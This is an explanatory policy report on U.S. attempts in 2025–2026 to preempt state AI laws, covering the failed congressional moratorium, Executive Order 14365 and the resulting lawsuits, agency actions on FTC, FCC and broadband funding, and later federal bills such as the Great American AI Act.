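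Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found some support for each side in the bill's text. The subsection that set the condition applied only to money made available after the bill became law, as Cruz said. But another clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that violated the moratorium, without limiting this to the new money. A state that accepted a little of the $500 million and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband grant.

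Utah shows how lopsided this bargain could be. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used it as an example because it had a $317 million BEAD allocation and a law requiring some businesses to disclose when customers are talking to AI. If the new money had followed the same proportions as the old, Utah's share would have been

317 / 42,450 × $500 million ≈ $3.7 million.

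Utah would have received less than $4 million, and it would have put $317 million at risk if it kept enforcing its disclosure law. Few states with AI laws would want those terms, so the moratorium's reach depended largely on whether states could refuse them.

Cruz's office said a state might lose its old funding only if it took the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still had to approve each state's spending plan, and could withhold approval until the state accepted the new money and its conditions. Lutnick made this fear more plausible by writing that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end the chaos of 50 state laws. As the Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions* (2025), the most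 likely way for the bill to do that was to make every state comply.

The moratorium's critics disagreed about whether the rewritten text of June 27 fixed the problems with the older broadband money. The Center for American Progress thought it fixed nearly all of them, but Bullock and Arnold thought they remained.

They also expected that AI companies could enforce the moratorium themselves by suing states, as airlines had done under the Airline Deregulation Act. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock argued that letting companies sue would violate the Byrd rule, because a company's right to sue can't be a necessary condition of a grant the company isn't a party to. The parliamentarian apparently never ruled on that point.

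### The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium partly because it threatened her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices, and laws protecting children. Her deal with Cruz cut the moratorium from ten years to five and named kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness."

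But the same sentence protected only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A defender of the deal could answer that the test applied only to the last item in the list, judge-made common law. Arnold and Bullock thought the placement of a comma suggested otherwise, and that it made little sense to worry that common law, which is general by nature, would single out AI.

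The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal. Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that the deal would also block old laws not usually associated with AI. Arkansas, for example, has restricted automated telemarketing calls since 1981. That law isn't generally applicable, because it treats a dialing machine differently from a person making a call, and the machine might count as an automated decision system.

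Blackburn backed out of the deal on the evening of June 30, about a day after it became public. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her as saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She and Cantwell then introduced an amendment whose operative text in the U.S. Senate draft was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m., and the budget bill became law without the moratorium.

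### Why the 99 to 1 vote overstates opposition

Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it. So the 99 senators who voted to strike it included some who wanted a moratorium but saw no point in voting for one that was about to lose.

Before the deal collapsed, the count was probably close to even. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them to strike it. News From The States' *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's vote-a-rama* listed Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson as expected opponents, which made Blackburn the likely fourth. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien,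 2025). That seems optimistic, because Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican, helped sponsor the amendment to strike. But Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived hours before the vote.

Some of those who helped defeat the moratorium did not oppose preemption in principle. Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws "until" it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, an essay published after the vote, Blackburn described states as trying different approaches that Congress could later draw on to set national standards.

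The House vote is also a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on Trump's entire tax and spending program. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the program, later opposed the moratorium.

### Cruz's framework and the defense bill

In September 2025, Cruz published a legislative framework that again included limits on state AI laws, along with a bill, the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles to developing or deploying their products. It would loosen federal regulation without replacing the state laws that Cruz wanted to block.

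The next attempt began on November 17, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the defense bill. Leaders often attach unrelated measures to that bill because few members want to vote against military funding. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported two days later that the leaders had not released the details.

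Trump endorsed the plan on social media and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." But the plan would have overridden most state AI laws without adding a federal framework, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*.

The defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule but needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside the Republican Party. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called preemption a "poison pill." Republicans were divided, with state officials and prominent Trump supporters among the opponents. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said leaders were "still looking at other places," according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The White House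 then returned to an executive order it had drafted in November.

### The coalition against both attempts

Transformer described an alliance against barring state AI laws that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. State officials gave the alliance much of its influence because many were Republicans, and Republicans in Congress couldn't easily dismiss them. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors' letter.

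| Who objected | What they opposed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Budget bill moratorium | 40 (Cantwell) or 37 (Blackburn) |
| State legislators | Budget bill moratorium | More than 260 |
| Republican governors | Budget bill moratorium | 17 |
| Advocacy and other organizations | The five-year compromise | More than 130 |
| State attorneys general | Broad preemption, November 2025 | 36 |

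The two counts of attorneys general in the summer may differ because Blackburn left out those from territories or the District of Columbia.

Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that without federal action the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity."

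### No federal rules in exchange

Garcia's objection applied equally to the defense bill. The budget bill offered states broadband and AI money for giving up their laws, but it gave their residents no new protection from AI. The defense bill proposal included neither the money nor any new protection.

The budget bill left out federal AI rules partly because of the procedure used to pass it. Rules on audits or chatbots would have faced the same Byrd rule problem as the moratorium, since their purpose isn't budgetary either. Republicans could use reconciliation to pay states to stop regulating AI, but they would have struggled to use it to regulate AI themselves. The defense bill had no such restriction, so leaving federal rules out of it was a choice.

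The defeats had other causes, including confusion over broadband money and the lack of any connection between state AI laws and defense, so it is hard to know whether a serious federal standard would have saved either proposal. It might have won over Blackburn, who had named the laws she wanted passed first, and perhaps Hawley, who told Axios, "I want to regulate." It would have been less likely to persuade Joe Allen, a Bannon ally who didn't trust either the technology companies or "an ineffective Congress" to govern AI.

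By the end of the year, some in the industry had begun to offer more concessions. Nathan Leamer runs an advocacy group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Late in the fight over the defense bill, he endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's judgment, would have seemed too expansive six months earlier.

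## The executive order of December 2025 and the disputes it started

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump told federal agencies to work against them with lawsuits, grant conditions and new interpretations of existing statutes. Nearly a year later, the order does not appear to have produced a court ruling against any state AI law. The agencies missed most of their deadlines, and most of the legal theories he told them to use are weak. The order has probably mattered more as political pressure on state legislators than as a legal tool.

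### What Trump told each agency to do

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The agencies are supposed to judge state laws by that standard.

| Agency and task | Deadline | What happened | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 | Lawsuits under the Constitution or existing federal rules |
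| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 | A statute on the department's telecommunications duties |
| Commerce Department: deny some BEAD money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | No rules by September 30 | The 2021 broadband statute |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list in April | The order names none |
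| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law preempts state rules on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1 | The federal ban on deceptive business practices |

Two of these tasks depend on the Commerce Department's list. The BEAD restriction applies only to states whose laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90 days start when Commerce publishes it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that all three tasks due on March 11 were still unfinished on April 24. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months.

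Trump did not define "onerous." The list must include at least laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. The first category is plainly aimed at Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since the order describes and criticizes that act. The second could cover the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois if the Commerce Department thought their disclosure rules violated the First Amendment.

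If the Commerce Department listed the Illinois audit law, the state could lose part of its broadband money, the Justice Department could sue, and the FCC could start work on a disclosure standard meant to replace the state's. Developers would still have to obey the law until a court blocked it or a valid federal rule displaced it.

The order's exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI apply only to the White House's proposal to Congress, which must leave those subjects to the states. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money don't exempt them. The administration has said it won't target child safety laws, but it could change that position.

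### xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force with a memo that made challenging state AI laws its "sole responsibility," according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that the order suggests two grounds for the task force's lawsuits, interference with interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, and allows any other. The second ground has limited use because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

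The department's first chance came when Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's 2024 act before it took effect. The suit made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) called AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression." If building a model is a form of expression, a duty to guard against discriminatory results can look like state control over what the developer may express.

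The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24. It had never intervened in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause. It may have done so partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private equal protection cases of general public importance.

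*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes two arguments the Justice Department made against the act. The first is that the act would have compelled developers to discriminate. It made them guard against unintentional disparate impact, meaning worse results for one race or sex that nobody intended, and the department says they could do that only by taking race and sex into account. The second is that the act permitted discrimination, because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity.

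The first argument would threaten much more than Colorado's law. Federal employment law also has disparate impact rules, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned that such claims could raise constitutional problems if they pushed people toward quotas. A developer can also reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by removing a factor unrelated to the job.

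The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions gives the second argument some support. But that case involved the admissions policies themselves, whereas Colorado had only declined to punish some private conduct under one statute. The department would have had to show that declining to punish that conduct amounted to discrimination by the state.

No court decided these questions. The court that paused enforcement on April 27 did not find the act unconstitutional. Colorado's attorney general had already agreed with xAI to hold off on enforcement (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). The court suspended the case's deadlines until it could rule on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet filed.

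Colorado then repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law on notices, explanations and human review. xAI's lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but the state was already moving away from the act. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) notes that a state working group had published a framework similar to the new law on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Governor Polis had also disliked the act from the start, and EPIC points out that he supported the ten-year federal moratorium. The executive order came before the working group's framework and may have had some influence too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of two years of industry lobbying.

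The rewrite removed much of what the plaintiffs objected to. EPIC thought it might make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. That seems especially likely for the Justice Department's claims, because the new law contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the new notice and documentation requirements as compelled speech.

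The court's order leaves xAI's filing deadline unclear. It gave xAI 28 days to file, counted from the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" replacing it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) interpreted this as 28 days after either the rules or a replacement law, so the deadline would have passed around June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the replacement. The order could also mean 28 days after Colorado adopts rules for the replacement law. If the attorney general finished those rules on January 1, 2027, xAI would have until January 29. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as still going in early October, with enforcement suspended and a hearing on the rules set for October 26.

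### A newer suit in Minnesota

xAI sued Minnesota on July 27 over HF 1606, which bans "nudification" tools that turn a picture of a real person into a fake nude. The law makes whoever controls an app or website liable if a user manages to create such an image, even if the company did not know or intend it, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI said its policies already prohibited this use and argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

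Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest on August 18. The department argued that the Minnesota law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. "Backs" is a little strong, because the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

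xAI lost the first round mainly because it had waited too long. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused, and on September 4 he also denied a preliminary injunction. He found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. xAI appealed the same day.

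The ruling lets Minnesota enforce the law while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, so the ruling gives almost no indication of whether other AI laws are constitutional.

### The commerce argument after *National Pork Producers*

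The order claims that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders." That legal argument would have been stronger before 2023, when all nine justices in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large practical effects in other states. The California rule at issue applied to pork from every state, including California, so the producers also couldn't show that it discriminated against out-of-state producers.

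They were left arguing that the law's burden on commerce was clearly excessive compared with its benefits, and on this the justices split. Three thought judges had no principled way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four thought the producers had not described a substantial enough burden. Four others, including Chief Justice Roberts, would have let the claim continue. (Justice Thomas and the opinion's author, Justice Gorsuch, belonged to both of the first two groups.)

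An AI company would face the same difficulty. A judge who can't weigh pork prices against the suffering of pigs is no better able to weigh the cost of a safety report against a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. The costs of a law such as SB 53 also look modest, since it requires large developers to publish documents that many of them already produce. SB 53 also applies the same terms to companies in California, where much of the industry is, as to companies elsewhere.

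The argument would be stronger against a state law that forced a developer to retrain a model, since the developer couldn't afford a separate version for one state. Four justices were already willing to hear a similar claim about pig farming. Challenges to state internet laws can also succeed, as one recently did in Utah. But the Justice Department would do better to wait for an unusually burdensome law than to start with the ones it complains about most.

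The president's policy does little to support a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a state law. The doctrine protects Congress's power over interstate commerce, so a court has no obvious reason to treat a law as more burdensome because it conflicts with an executive order.

### Free speech and required disclosures

The administration has a better argument under the First Amendment, at least against some laws. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and many state AI laws require companies to publish information.

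Courts are fairly tolerant of required factual disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that clients might still owe court costs. A state can usually require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court applied this standard strictly and blocked a California law that required some pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded abortions.

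The most relevant case is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take a position on contested political questions.

State AI disclosures range between these cases:

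- Colorado's notice that an employer uses hiring software is close to the one in *Zauderer*. It states a fact that the employer knows and applicants may want to know.
- California's AB 2013 requires a summary of training data, which is also mostly factual. A federal court has already declined to block it.
- SB 53's safety frameworks are harder. Reporting an incident is factual, but a developer that explains which catastrophic risks it takes seriously, and how much risk is too much, is giving an opinion.

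California would argue that SB 53 lets developers describe their own practices in their own words, and that a billion dollars in damage is a less politically loaded subject than "disinformation." That seems partly right, but a developer that considers catastrophic risk largely imaginary could say that the state is forcing it to discuss a controversy on the state's terms. A court could rule for either side. Finding a plaintiff would also be difficult, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI endorsed the similar law in Illinois.

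Laws that restrict what a model produces raise the separate question of whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she wasn't prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that it does. If higher courts hold that it is speech, xAI's claim against Minnesota and challenges to many chatbot laws would become stronger.

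### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, sixteen weeks late. Its members approved it by 2 to 0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and the commission built its theory on the second kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

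1. People who use an AI system expect it to pursue the objectives they asked for.
2. A company that secretly steers the system toward something else, such as an ideological goal, deceives them and violates Section 5.
3. A state law against algorithmic discrimination pressures companies to alter outputs in this way.
4. A company that obeys the state law may therefore violate the federal one.
5. Federal law prevails, so the state law is preempted as far as the two conflict.

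The FTC (2026) wrote in its announcement that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models." It said such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal ..."

The fourth step is the weakest. EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC hadn't shown how a company deceives anyone by complying with a consumer protection law. Deception requires something misleading, so a company could usually avoid it by disclosing what it did. If a vendor tells employers that it tested its hiring software for bias and changed the scoring, the employers know what they are buying, and the vendor can comply with both laws.

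The third step also has problems. If software marks women down for reasons unrelated to the job, correcting the error makes its scores more accurate. The FTC's concern is more reasonable where a company gives up some accuracy to bring two groups' results closer together and doesn't tell anyone. Colorado's 2024 act might have encouraged that in some cases. The law that replaced it doesn't require companies to change their outputs, so it is an odd target for the FTC's statement, which was issued seven weeks after Polis signed that law. PPC Land nonetheless describes the statement as aimed at the revised law.

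Precedent suggests that the commission couldn't preempt state law this way even if its reasoning were sound. In 1990 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC rule against state restrictions on optometrists, holding that Section 5 did not let the commission treat a state's own laws as unfair practices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its drug labeling rules preempted state injury claims, partly because the agency had given the states no chance to comment. The FTC did invite comments, but a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and judges can disagree with it. Since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

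Even if the commission preempted nothing, a company it investigated for changing outputs to comply with a state law might decide that obeying the state was too risky. In a joint comment to the FTC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also argued that the statement would invite officials to pressure developers informally.

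Its free speech objection uses the administration's own argument against it. If Colorado can't tell xAI what its model should produce, it is hard to see why the FTC could. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that some supporters of preemption noticed the problem too, and others doubted that the statement would work.

The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement appears to remain a proposal. Even if it were made final, a company that wanted to escape a state law would still have to persuade a court.

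### Whether the FCC can preempt state AI laws

The FCC's position is even weaker. Congress gave it power over communication by wire and radio, which covers telephone networks and broadcasters but does not obviously cover companies that train AI models. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court said a federal agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt a state law, until Congress grants it that power.

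A more recent defeat, over net neutrality, is an even closer parallel to AI. In 2017 the FCC decided that it lacked authority to make internet providers treat all traffic equally, and it tried to stop states from imposing their own net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court struck down that blanket preemption in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), reasoning that the commission couldn't preempt state law in an area where it had no power to regulate. An FCC standard for AI would therefore need a statute that puts AI models under the commission's authority, and Trump's order doesn't cite one.

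### Conditions on broadband money

About $21 billion of BEAD's $42 billion was left after the first round of state plans. The administration credits the savings to its decision to favor the cheapest technology over fiber. States hoped to spend much of the leftover money on "non-deployment" uses, meaning anything other than building networks, such as digital literacy classes or cheaper devices. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny this money to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

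Critics thought Cruz's moratorium could put a state's entire broadband grant at risk. Under the order, a state that fails the condition loses access only to non-deployment funds, but those funds are 42 times the $500 million in new money that Cruz offered.

The department has repeatedly put off the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported in March that the department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), said it needed more time to review comments. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told Congress in June that the guidance would come "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3 the agency instead announced another round of network building and left guidance on other uses for later, according to Roll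 Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

Republican senators also want the money, which may help explain the delay. Deb Fischer of Nebraska hopes to use it for precision agriculture. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana joined four senators outside their party in urging the department to release the guidance. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reports that by November 12 states had lists of locations for the new construction round and about three months to settle challenges to them. Spending on that round will reduce the amount that can be withheld over AI laws.

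If Commerce does impose the condition, a state's claim of coercion would probably fail. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold highway money worth less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it stopped Congress from threatening Medicaid money worth more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. Dividing the BEAD remainder equally among the program's 56 states and territories gives

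$21 billion / 56 = $375 million

each. For a state that spends $60 billion a year, that is about 0.6 percent of one year's budget, much closer to the highway case.

States have better arguments about authority and fair notice. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to expand internet access and did not mention AI laws. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department tried to make police grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement. Appeals courts in Chicago and Philadelphia held that Congress had not given the department the power to do so. The appeals court in New York disagreed, so the question is less settled than critics of the AI order sometimes imply.

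The administration's best reply is that the BEAD statute lets NTIA approve uses it considers necessary to the program's goals. That is probably why Trump required the agency to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband networks. Such a threat would be hard to show, because a California rule on chatbots doesn't make it harder to extend broadband to rural homes.

A dispute over other BEAD conditions gives some idea of what might follow. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted its funding in early November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its requirement that certain companies offer phone service to everyone in their area. A state with an AI law could likewise take the money, keep enforcing the law and leave the federal government to decide whether to contest this.

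Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could qualify by signing an agreement not to enforce it during the grant. These conditions could affect a university or a police department with no connection to AI policy, though each agency would again need authority from the statute that created its grant.

### Pressure on Republican legislators

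The White House has also contacted state legislators directly, which requires no statute and gives courts nothing to review. Axios described its calls to Republican states about AI bills it disliked as a "whack-a-mole approach" that substituted for a federal policy.

The clearest case is Utah, where Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286 in early 2026. The bill would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. In February the White House sent a Republican leader in the state senate a short memo categorically opposing the bill and calling it "unfixable." The memo included no amendments that would have made the bill acceptable, even though Trump had told his advisers in the order to leave child safety, among other subjects, to the states. The bill died that session, in a state where Republicans control both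 chambers and the governor defends states' right to regulate AI.

The evidence from Florida is more mixed. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, pushed for an AI "bill of rights" with protections for children who use chatbots. The state Senate passed a version in its regular 2026 session, but the House did not take it up, and Speaker Daniel Perez said AI was a matter for the federal government. Perez was echoing Trump's position, but he had also been feuding with DeSantis over other issues for more than a year, so the bill might have failed even without the White House's involvement.

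Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states that passed AI laws in 2026 without greatly reducing the number of laws. The total by July was only slightly lower than a year earlier, and some of that drop could have other causes, such as fewer legislatures being in session or the collapse of support for Colorado-style bills. Republican states also kept regulating companion chatbots. The White House seems to have had more success against bills on frontier models, where a phone call can stop a bill even if courts would have been unlikely to strike down the resulting law.

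## The federal bills of 2026 that pair AI rules with preemption

In 2025, Republican leaders asked Congress to override state AI laws and offered almost no federal rules in exchange. The main proposals of 2026 include some federal rules, and they have come to preempt less. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on catastrophic risks from AI models but leave most other state AI laws in force. Its lead Democratic sponsor now wants to let states keep stricter rules even on catastrophic risks. None of these bills had become law by early December.

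### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. The framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning power over data centers, and control over how their own police and schools use AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security.

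The House bills that followed also treat development as a federal subject. That makes sense for training, since a company can't train a separate frontier model for each state. The phrase "undue burdens" is much less helpful. Colorado's requirement that employers explain a rejection is a burden on companies that use AI, and people will disagree about whether it is undue. If Congress copied the phrase into a statute, judges would have to decide that question separately for each law.

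Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House framework. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented it as a way to write President Trump's executive order into law and create "one rulebook" for AI. Blackburn contrasted the draft with "AI amnesty" and said it would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. This is consistent with her 2025 position that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections.

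The GUARDRAILS Act takes the opposite approach and would repeal the executive order. Repeal would end the order's instructions on lawsuits, broadband money and new agency standards, but it would probably change little in court. The order has not displaced any state law, and the Justice Department could still challenge state laws on constitutional grounds.

### How Mythos and Fable 5 changed the debate

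Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led the Trump administration to take national security risks from AI more seriously. Bullock says that the White House then called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive hacking abilities before release.

Mythos also helped produce a bipartisan bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. The two released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4.

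Eight days later, the administration issued the export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock took no position on whether the order was wise, but thought it made legislation urgent. The episode probably also gave AI companies a new reason to want a federal statute, because it could limit what officials do to them in an emergency.

### The June draft and the words "specifically regulating"

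The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had sections on schools, fraud, cybersecurity and the workforce as well as catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the bill incorporated several existing bipartisan bills. The bill's safety rules resembled those of California and New York, but it would also have required large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen these auditors, with an authorized budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

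In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Both this bar and the section on licensed auditors would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since developers would have had up to a year to hire the auditors, licensed audits might have lasted only about two years.

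In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize," because it would put similar duties into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. The office listed California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of the state's watermarking law as preempted. The distinction would hardly matter to a company sued under SB 53, because the state law would be unenforceable either way. It matters more to the public, because the draft would replace the three safety laws with federal duties but would not impose any duty comparable to AB 2013 on smaller developers.

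Bullock's main objection was that courts would probably preempt much more than the sponsors intended. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have no direct precedent to follow.
2. When judges interpret similar clauses, they often look at what a state law does and not only at the subject it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court treated a ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses.
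3. The draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough.
4. A state law could therefore fall if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model, even if the law was written as a rule about chatbots or hiring software.

The draft's wording was narrower than "relating to," which would have covered almost any law that mentions AI, but broader than the CAN-SPAM Act's "expressly regulates," which covers only laws that name the preempted subject. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt AB 2013, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules, and parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said the draft would preserve laws on such material.

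Bullock's reading is convincing for AB 2013 and the Texas ban, but less so for Colorado. The draft preserved state laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, including how companies offer or use it. Most of Colorado's duties fall on employers and others who use software to make decisions. Software vendors must give their customers documentation, but they do this when they offer the product. A court might still decide that the documentation rule regulates training, because the rule covers the categories of training data. The court would have less reason to strike down the employer's duty to explain a rejection.

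Child-safety laws were a harder case. A company might comply with a rule on suicidal users by adding a filter after training, or it might have to retrain the model. Under Bullock's reading, the law's validity could depend on whether a filter was enough. That would be strange, because a better filter could save a law that would otherwise be preempted.

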